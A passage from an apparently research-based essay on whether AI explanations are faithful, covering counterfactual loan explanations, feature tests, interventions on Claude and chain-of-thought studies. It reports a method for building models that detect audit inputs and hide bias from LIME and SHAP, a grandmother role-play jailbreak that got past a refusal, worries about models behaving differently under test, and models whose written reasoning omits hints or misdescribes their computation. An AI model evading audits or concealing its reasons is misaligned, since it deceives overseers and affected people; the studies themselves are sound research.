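| Income up by $2,500 and debt down by $2,500 | 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875 |

The extra income is the smallest change, so it becomes the explanation. Because this distance adds up absolute differences, the search tends to alter few features, which keeps the message short. If the distance added up squared dollar amounts, the search would choose the mixed change. The search also stops slightly short of the target. With amounts in thousands of dollars, it returns a raise of $4,950 when λ is 1 and $4,995 when λ is 10, so the lender should round up and run the model again before sending the notice.

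The lender needs access to the model to run this search, but the applicant learns only about the model's outputs. The counterfactual would still be true if the lender used the enormous lookup table, and she would have the same reason to act on it. It would be false of the postcode model, because extra income would not change that model's decision. The counterfactual can also help her contest the decision. If she earns $66,000, she can see that she was refused because the lender had her income wrong. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a counterfactual that changed only the applicant's credit use would have revealed the factor that the notice left out.

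Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One white student would have needed an LSAT score of 34, while one black student would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white. The black student's explanation exposed the network's use of race, but the white students' explanations, from the same network, mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They consider large-scale statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

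Acting on a counterfactual can also go wrong. The method treats features as independent, but an applicant who moves to a better-paid job also has less time with her current employer, and the model may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals and working out combined changes, such as a new income and a new career. Even then, the explanation describes the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she applies again.

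The same reasoning applies to controls. If a chatbot has a slider labelled "simpler language", its user needs the replies to become simpler when she moves it, but she doesn't need to know whether it steers the model's activations or adds a hidden sentence to her prompt. The slider does have to work for everything she is likely to ask, and it must not change other things without her knowledge. If it also makes the chatbot omit a drug's side effects, she may never notice. Output faithfulness is therefore a demanding standard for a control, even though testing it doesn't require looking inside the model.

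### Claims tested on the model

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* extends this approach to prose explanations that a language model writes about another model. Its method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and treats each as a hypothesis. It looks at the evidence for each claim and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and rerunning the model being explained. FAX keeps a claim if the result supports it and removes or rewrites it if the result contradicts it. If the test is inconclusive, FAX omits the claim or marks it as uncertain.

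Such a test can guarantee only claims of the form π(s′) = a, meaning that the model π selects action a on the edited input s′. A method such as SHAP instead infers a feature's importance from intermediate calculations, which can misrepresent the model. The guarantee assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots often don't, so a tested claim about one would have to state how often the output changes.

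Most claims people want from an explanation go further than this. In the paper's example, a program playing an open-world game makes a stone pickaxe, and the draft explanation is that it prioritises iron. FAX can test this claim by removing the iron-related features from the game state. If the program then does something else, FAX counts the claim as corroborated, but the test shows only that the iron made a difference in this situation.

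Refutation can also mislead. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has high debts or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. If FAX removed her debts, the model would still refuse her, so FAX would reject the claim that her debts counted against her, even though they did.

These tests can still catch serious errors. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* describes a hypothetical model that predicts epilepsy from medically irrelevant facts, such as days since the patient's last visit, but attributes its predictions to her white blood cell count and hormone levels. The paper gives this as a reason to demand faithful explanations in medicine. Rerunning the model with a different blood count would expose the false explanation. As with the postcode model, though, someone would have to think of the right edit to find the real cause.

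The FAX researchers tested their method on 41 questions about three game-playing programs with different goals. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the program would do after particular edits, and the researchers ran the program to check them. On average, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. A version of FAX that revised its drafts without testing them scored 18%, so the gain came from the tests. But more than half of the predictions still failed, which suggests that even an explanation whose claims have survived testing may be a poor guide to other edits. Some failures may be due to errors by the language model that made the predictions, and the study did not test the explanations on people.

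On more familiar tasks, such as predicting diabetes or reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. Random explanations would score about 0.5. The language model could apparently guess from general knowledge how such classifiers behave, and by the output standard its guesses were good explanations. But they became less accurate when the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, while FAX's score held steady.

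### Explanations as arguments

Many self-explanations contain nothing that anyone could test by editing the input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that these can still be valuable. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially highly actionable, meaning they can help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They propose that readers treat a self-explanation as an argument to assess on its merits, rather than as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. A medical system could, for example, present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. They also suggest using language models to put technical explanations into plain words and to give a group opposing arguments before it decides.

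This proposal fits the output view, because an argument can be good however it was produced. A doctor who can assess the clinical evidence for a diagnosis loses nothing if the model reached that diagnosis in some other way. One-sided evidence may still mislead her, because she can assess what the system shows her but may not notice what is missing.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. These statements fit awkwardly with the advice to read self-explanations as arguments. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish between acting on an argument's content and acting on what it says about the model. The argument's origin doesn't matter to a person who acts only on its content, but if she is trying to contest the model's decision or repair a fault in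 the model, a false account of the model's reasons may lead her to the wrong part of her file or the wrong part of the model. The paper is an opinion piece without experiments, so it provides no evidence that people can make this distinction when they read a fluent explanation.

### What people accept from each other

A judge who explains a sentence doesn't describe her neurons, and nobody asks her to. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, infer that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly like this before rejecting it:

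1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that such systems should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the worry is a mistake.

In support of the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that people often don't know what influenced their decisions. A loan officer may favour a well-groomed applicant without realising it, and a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to justify it. They also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between levels of explanation. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" explains Mary's evening in terms of her beliefs and desires. A description of her brain states would be much longer and less useful for understanding her choice. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should aim for a level similar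 to that of beliefs and desires. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to rules that demand access to a system's internals, because such rules could keep the most capable systems out of areas where they might do the most good.

The comparison with people is a good argument against putting activations on a loan notice. It gives much less support to the output view, because a human reason is a short, high-level claim about what led to a decision. If Mary really stayed in to avoid her sister, the explanation given for her evening is false, even if it correctly predicts that she will stay in next Saturday too. The comparison therefore supports giving short explanations, but they still have to be true. The US rule on actual reasons also applies to decisions by human loan officers. An officer who refused an applicant because of her looks but cited her debts would put the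 lender in breach, and this could be established without a brain scan.

The second premise is also weak. If loan officers often misreport their reasons, a lender that replaces them with a model has a chance to do better. Its engineers can copy the model, rerun it on an altered application and read its activations, which they can't do with a loan officer. A demand that would be pointless for people may therefore be reasonable for models. It may also be more urgent, because a lender can use one model for every application. A hidden fault in that model affects all the applicants, whereas prejudices vary from officer to officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, though only in two kinds of situation.

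People also draw on long experience of one another when they interpret a reason. Someone who hears that Mary is saving for a house can guess that she would turn down an expensive holiday but might go to a free concert. The same reason from a model may not support the same guesses, so researchers have to measure whether it does. A judge's reasons also constrain her later decisions, because she can expect lawyers to quote them back to her in the next case. A chatbot's stated reason does not constrain its next conversation in this way.

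These differences justify asking more of models than of people, but they don't show that the higher standard must concern the model's internals. A higher standard is practical because models are easy to rerun, which also makes counterfactuals and tested claims possible.

### Limits that the defenders accept

Fok and Weld limit their claim that faithfulness matters less than verifiability to "a single isolated decision". Someone who uses the same system every day also has to learn when to rely on it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with this, and may also help people find faults in a model or judge whether its reasoning will generalise. A radiologist who can't check every scan has to decide which ones need a second look. A record of the system's past errors would help her, but she would learn little from it about a kind of scan the system had never processed.

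Tested claims are no more reliable in new situations, because a valid counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause or a stable rule, as *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* acknowledges. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* gives an example in which GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to produce napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When the user asked it to play a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied. Someone who had concluded from the first explanation that the word "napalm" would always trigger a refusal would have been wrong, but a test that deleted the word from the original request might well have seemed to confirm that conclusion.

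Output tests also assume that a model responds to a test as it would to a real case. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificially altered inputs can contain patterns that let a language model pass a test of its explanations without revealing its reasoning. The assumption is fairly safe for an ordinary loan model, because nothing in its training would lead it to treat test applications differently from real ones. It is less safe for a capable chatbot, for the reasons given in the argument about hidden aims. Herrewijnen and colleagues also concede that self-explanations are not enough for autonomous systems when the stakes are high, and that such systems need stronger monitoring.

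## How the two kinds of faithfulness are tested

An auditor can test output faithfulness by editing inputs and rerunning the model, but it is less obvious how to test internal faithfulness. A network's activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them that the model compared income with debt. Researchers who make such a claim usually cite the model's subsequent output as evidence. If outputs are the only evidence, internal faithfulness may seem to be the same as output faithfulness.

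### Keeping and removing features

Many explanations name a few features of the input, such as some words of a text or some fields on an application, as the reasons for an output. A keep test gives the model only the named features and checks that its score for the original answer stays high. A remove test takes the named features away and checks that the score falls. Shanklin and colleagues analyse versions by DeYoung and colleagues, who call these properties sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If s(x) is the model's score for its answer on the full input x, and R is the set of named features, the tests compute

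keep: s(x) − s(only R)

remove: s(x) − s(everything except R).

A good explanation has a small keep difference and a large remove difference, but the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model computes the score s = max(3a, 2b + 2c), where each letter is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 4. One explanation names a, and another names b.

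| Named feature | Score with only that feature | Score without it | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The keep test favours a and the remove test favours b, but both tests are working correctly. Feature a can produce most of the score alone, but it isn't needed here, because b and c produce 4 without it. Although feature b produces less alone, removing it lowers the score.

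The two tests still conflict when an explanation names more features. The score of 4 came from b and c, so anyone who could read the formula would name those two. The keep test supports that choice, since b and c alone still score 4. But removing them lowers the score only to 3, because the score then comes from a, whereas removing a and b lowers it to 2. The remove test therefore ranks a and b higher, even though a made no difference to the original score.

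Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result with a third test, which measures how well an explanation's importance numbers predict the change in score when the input changes. They construct a score over four features and three explanations of the same output, and each test ranks a different explanation highest. One explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet when the model is given only that explanation's top two features, its score falls from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving oddly.

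Both tests also require a decision about what removal means. The income field in an application can't be left empty, so the tester has to enter zero, an average or some other value. Subhash and colleagues report that importance scores depend heavily on this choice. Deleting words from a text leaves fragments that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score then falls, the model may have relied on the deleted words, or it may just handle fragments badly.

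A careful edit can reduce this problem. Oh and Jin describe networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest x-rays. Heat-maps for these networks highlighted the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the markers affected the output, researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks weren't merely reacting to a tampered image. The markers did affect the output, as the heat-maps had indicated, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

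A tester can also use unedited inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures that do this. Consistency is the probability that inputs with the same explanation get the same output. Sufficiency, which here does not mean the keep test, is the probability that another input that fits the explanation gets the same output as the input being explained. For example, if the explanation for labeling a photo "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, other photos that contain zebras should get that label too.

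In the loan example, the lender attaches "income exceeded debt by enough" to every approval by the postcode model and the opposite to every refusal, so consistency is perfect whatever the model does. Sufficiency is also perfect for past applicants. But if the two new applicants count equally with the two past ones, sufficiency falls to one half, because two of the four people have incomes that exceed their debts by enough, and the model approves one and refuses the other.

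Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise that such scores depend on the population. An explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. They also show that nobody can verify an explanation system from examples if its explanations hardly ever apply to more than one input, which is a serious limitation for chatbots' free-text explanations. They begin by saying that explanations should reflect a classifier's inner workings, but their measures would give the income model and the lookup table the same scores.

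### Choosing between tests that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to choose between conflicting tests. They describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one score. They rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The remove test, for example, counts a fall in the model's score as favourable, and it uses only one altered input, so there is nothing to combine.

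Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because each defines its own quantity, not because they measure the same quantity imperfectly. Improving the measurements therefore won't show an auditor which test is right. To choose a test, she has to decide what people will take the explanation to mean, what the rules require it to disclose and what purpose the disclosure serves.

Shanklin and colleagues try this on the Wells Fargo procedure for credit notices, which compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, because one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the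 passing score, and because applicants need to know where they fell short. The choice of profile could easily change the stated reasons. If an applicant with eight years of credit history is compared with someone who has twenty, the length of her history may look like her main problem, even if the lender regularly approves people with eight years.

The framework gives less help with joint effects, which are why that procedure left the applicant's credit use off her notice. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons for and against dividing a joint effect between factors, and leave the question open. This gap matters, since the formula max(3a, 2b + 2c) caused trouble because its features interact.

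### Models built to fool the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the assumption that a model treats test inputs as it treats real ones. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate don't resemble real data, as *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) points out. The developer can therefore train a separate classifier to tell the copies from real records, and use it to switch between two models:

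e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial.

Here f might decide by race, while ψ uses some harmless feature. Real applicants or defendants get f's decisions, but LIME and SHAP mostly receive ψ's outputs, so their explanations identify the harmless feature as important. Slack and colleagues built extremely biased classifiers this way using several real datasets, including the COMPAS records, and LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations for them.

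Researchers have since developed defences. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes an algorithm that detects the switch by looking for outputs that are unusual for their inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP substantially improved bias detection. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), researchers manipulated a model trained on data about crime in US communities. SHAP ranked race as the most important feature in only 4% of its explanations and an invented harmless feature in 87%. The paper's new method ranked race first in 90.5%.

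So the original attack no longer defeats every available method, but a developer who knows how a defence works may still get around it. The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a proof that developers can disguise unfair models even when the public can see the models' predictions, so long as auditors rely on explanations added afterwards and don't inspect the model directly. The review adds that such audits can still be useful in practice, though their theoretical guarantees are limited.

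This partly supports the internal view, since anyone who opened the program would find two models and a switch. But the explanations also failed by the output standard. They misdescribed what the model did with real people, because LIME and SHAP had tested it on the wrong inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, since its contributions always add up to the output apart from a constant, but it can still attribute that output to the wrong feature.

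An auditor who suspects the trick can look for two real applicants who differ only in race. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) prove that if two such applicants get different decisions, she can detect that an explanation has left race out. They warn that the data may contain no such pair. The auditor could create one by editing a real application. The developer's switch might detect the edit, although one changed field is probably harder to detect than many.

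Schneider and colleagues also measure whether an explanation matches the one from a trusted reference method, for which they suggest LIME or SHAP. The false explanation of a model like those Slack and colleagues built would pass this check, because the reference method would give the same explanation.

Tools that use a network's internals can also mislead. Access to the internals helps only if the method uses it to check the right claim. Some heat-maps of a network's decisions use gradients, which describe how small changes in the input would affect the output. Researchers calculate gradients by working back through the network. Subhash and colleagues describe a 2019 attack in which Heo and colleagues adjusted a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that heat-maps of its decisions became misleading while its predictions remained sound.

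### Changing the inside

A program could compute 7² − 3² by squaring both numbers and subtracting (49 − 9 = 40), or by multiplying their difference by their sum (4 × 10 = 40). The two methods agree for every pair of numbers, because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), so an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which one the program uses, however many inputs she tries.

A researcher who can change the program's intermediate values can tell which method it used. If she changes the 4 to 5 and the program outputs 50, it multiplied that value by 10. A program that squares its inputs has no such step, and changing its 49 to 50 would make it output 41. In an intervention test like this, the researcher changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that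 the check must be independent of the explanation and able to refute it. This test could have refuted the explanation, because the output could have stayed at 40.

In a neural network, the researcher first has to find the difference, 4. A probe might find it in the activations of a network that uses squares, because a network can represent the difference without using it. Changing that 4 would leave the output at 40, so an intervention gives better evidence than a probe about what the network uses.

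Interventions can also put a network into an internal state it would never reach on its own. Only the inputs 7.5 and 2.5 have a difference of 5 and a sum of 10, so if the network has only processed whole numbers, its response to that combination may not reveal how it normally works. Changing the 4 to 6 would be safer, since 8 and 2 have a difference of 6 and a sum of 10, and the output should be 60. Deleting words from a text causes a similar problem by giving the network an unfamiliar input.

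Keep and remove tests can also conflict when applied to a network's internal states. If a, b and c in the formula max(3a, 2b + 2c) are internal states instead of input features, removing a still changes nothing, even though a alone would produce most of the score. An intervention on a state may therefore have no effect either because the network doesn't use that state or because it has a backup.

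Another kind of test changes the model's internals and measures the effect on the explanation instead of the output. Subhash and colleagues describe experiments in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some heat-map methods responded strongly, but others produced ambiguous maps that could mislead a user, perhaps because they mostly trace edges in the image. A heat-map that looks the same whatever the network has learned can't describe its computation. Passing this test proves little, though, because a meaningless pattern generated from the weights would also change whenever they did.

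### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Šekrst and Geld's main example of an intervention test is a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned to associate the whole question with "Austin", with no intermediate step.

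The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers associate with a concept, not a field of the input. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered, but the two-step explanation was still a hypothesis. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, leaving the question unchanged, and the model answered "Sacramento".

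This result is much better evidence than the correct answer "Austin", which both explanations predict. If the model had simply associated the question with Austin, we would have no reason to expect it to name the capital of California. The result also supports the specific claim that the model uses the internal state to select which capital to name.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the features came from a substitute model, a cross-layer transcoder that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude. The toy experiments on transcoders showed that a good imitation can work differently inside. The graph therefore directly explains the substitute, and it explains Claude only if the two work alike.

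The swap partly compensates for this, because the researchers observed its effect on Claude's own output. If the substitute had misrepresented how Claude found the answer, the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces but doesn't remove the dependence on the substitute, since the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

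The result also leaves some uncertainty about how Claude normally answers. Inserting the California feature shows that later stages of the model can use whichever US state is represented there. But a second route, straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", may usually contribute too, and the inserted feature may have overpowered it. Suppressing the Texas feature without inserting another would help to test this, because a strong direct route should still produce "Austin".

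Even the label "Texas" is an interpretation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a feature that activates in the same way for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities as a group, or for large cities in the southern United States. More interventions could narrow this down. If the feature stands for Texas, inserting it into a question about another state's capital should produce "Austin", and into a question about a state's largest city should produce "Houston".

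Šekrst and Geld note that each graph takes a great deal of human work, in addition to training the transcoder, whereas people use a production model billions of times a day. Researchers therefore can't run a separate experiment of this kind for every reply that a display explains. At best, they could test a sample of the explanations and report what share were right.

### What remains in dispute

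The methods used in the arithmetic example and the Dallas experiment rely on outputs as evidence, but they can still test internal faithfulness separately from output faithfulness. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, and let f(x; h → h′) be its output for the same input when someone changes the internal state h to h′. An explanation with output faithfulness has to be right about f(x′) for related inputs x′. One with internal faithfulness also has to be right about f(x; h → h′) for the states it describes. The squaring and factor explanations agree about every f(x′), but one of them is wrong about the output when someone changes the 4 to a 5.

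A defender of the output view might reply that this only restates the dispute. She accepts that two mechanisms would respond differently if someone tampered with them, but she thinks an applicant or a student has no reason to care.

Oh and Jin's argument about scientific models helps show what the restatement adds. They imagine two models that correctly predict a natural phenomenon for every possible input, though only one shares the phenomenon's internal structure. Because the predictions are identical, a scientist cannot tell from them which model she has. If she correctly believes that her model works as nature does, she is right only by luck. Oh and Jin are writing about whether a model matches the world, but the same reasoning applies to whether an explanation matches a model, as the lookup table illustrates.

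So output testing cannot establish internal faithfulness, even with unlimited inputs. Oh and Jin say that to close their own gap, scientists need other evidence, such as established theory or interventions on the phenomenon itself. An engineer with access to a model is better placed than most scientists because she can copy it, change any number inside it and run it again. Closing the gap is therefore a practical problem for her, though the gap remains for an outsider who can only send inputs to the model.

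Interventions don't close the gap completely either. Oh and Jin observe that even when designers force a model to match a phenomenon's main parts and connections, it may still carry out each step by entirely different means. Similarly, an explanation can pass an intervention test without showing how the model carries out each step. Changing the 4 to 5 shows that the program multiplies 4 by 10, but not how. It may look up the product in a table or add 10 four times, and both methods give 50 after the change. If the program adds, changing its running total from 20 to 21 would reveal this, because the answer would become 41, but it wouldn't show how the program does each addition.

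Internal faithfulness does not have to mean a true account of every detail, a standard Jacovi and Goldberg already rejected as a "unicorn", so this regress does not rule it out. Someone has to decide how much detail is enough, and that depends on what the person using the explanation might change. A loan applicant can change only her application, so she needs an explanation that is right about the effects of changing it. The engineer who wants to raise the lender's margin to $25,000 needs to know that the model contains a margin and where it is, but not how the model subtracts debt from income.

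An overseer who suspects a hidden aim has a harder case to test, because she is worried about the model's outputs in a situation she can't stage convincingly. She might instead change the internal state that seems to represent being in a test and see whether the model behaves differently. The result is reliable only if she has identified that state correctly, and the change may put the model into a condition it would never reach by itself. Despite these limits, the internal test can give her evidence that she can't get from any input available to her.

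Thinking in terms of interventions narrows the dispute considerably for these three people, because they can ask which changes an explanation must get right and look for a test that makes those changes. It does less to settle the argument about the reasons lenders owe applicants. Someone who believes that a false account of a decision wrongs the applicant will still object to it, even if the applicant will never change anything inside the model.

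## Whether a model's own account predicts what it does

Intervention tests take too much work to run on every reply, so chatbot users have to rely on what the model writes, either a chain of thought before its answer or a self-explanation after it. Some experimenters plant a cause of the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it, and often it doesn't. Others check whether the text helps someone predict the model's answers to further questions, and usually it does.

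### Planted hints

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a model's answers, so there is usually nothing to compare its text with. Turpin and colleagues got round this in 2023 by supplying a reason themselves. They added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the design as sets of similar cases that differ in a biasing feature, which affects the final answer although none of the chains of thought mentions it. (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

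In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the experiment to 12 models with public weights.

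Each of Young's models answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Young left the sixth hint out of the comparison because it only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Young counted a written hint as influencing the model if the model's answer changed to the wrong option, which happened in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought presented the hint as something the answer depended on. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of this variation.

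Young also tried a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags list B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
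| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key, and it is B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the methods measure different things. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will check for itself, and then give a derivation of B. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor. So the percentages depend partly on what counts as acknowledging an influence, and also on how the hints are worded. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion.

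Some explanations that leave out the hint may also be accurate. Young compared one run without the hint with one run that included it, and a model that was nearly evenly split between two answers might have switched for some other reason. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened.

Even so, the order of the rows in Claude's column is worrying. Models acknowledged hints that involved cheating most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. Social pressure is the more common of the two in ordinary use, because users often tell a chatbot what they or an expert already think and rarely paste in a stolen answer key.

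By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which may simply have led them to give short replies that left out the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

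*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such artificial hints significantly more often than other models do. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them.

### Whether the model uses its own working

A chain of thought could mention every influence and still play no part in producing the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the text before the model gave its final answer. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what share of the whole people own at least four, so it multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. That answer depended on the chain of thought, because when the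 researchers changed 24% to 20% in the text, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

In other tests, researchers cut the model's working short, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the chain of thought didn't help merely by giving the model more time to compute. Rewording made little difference, which suggests the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

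How much the model relied on its chain of thought varied widely by task. On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain of thought, so it presumably had the answer before it wrote anything.

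Lanham and colleagues point out, however, that reasoning can be faithful even if the model writes it after settling on an answer, and unfaithful even if the model relies on it. A later re-examination, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raises a related worry. A model that can answer a question immediately will score badly on tests of reliance because it doesn't need its written reasoning, even if that reasoning is accurate. This complicates Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models relied less on their chains of thought for most tasks.

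### Carrying the one

Unlike these experiments, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model, using the same method as for the Dallas question. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

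The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic without such guidance, and so developed its own methods.

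An intervention supports part of this account. The network used the same internal feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" when it completed the year in a journal citation. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore seems to use the last-digit route. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are.

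The schoolbook account misdescribes the computation, but it predicts the answer to every sum the model gets right. It would also help a child learn addition, though it might not help someone predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only on sums that require carrying. A model whose rough estimate is too far off could be wrong by ten on any sum, including 31 + 42, which requires no carrying.

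Other accounts by the same company's models were accurate. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, its written steps matched internal features that represented the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding a match, because the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the model does. But a reader who had only the text could not have told the accurate steps from the invented ones.

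### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, asks what a reader can do with a self-explanation. The test has five steps:

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
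3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the first model's answer and the new case, but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The researchers run the first model on the new case and mark both predictions.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

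NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the predictor's error rate before it saw the explanation, so NSG is the share of those errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net change in accuracy, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, so NSG was 34.7%. The normalisation can change which model looks better. Explanations by Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.06 points and those by Gemini 3 Flash by 7.81, but Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because predictions about Flash had fewer errors to begin with.

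Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and income, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

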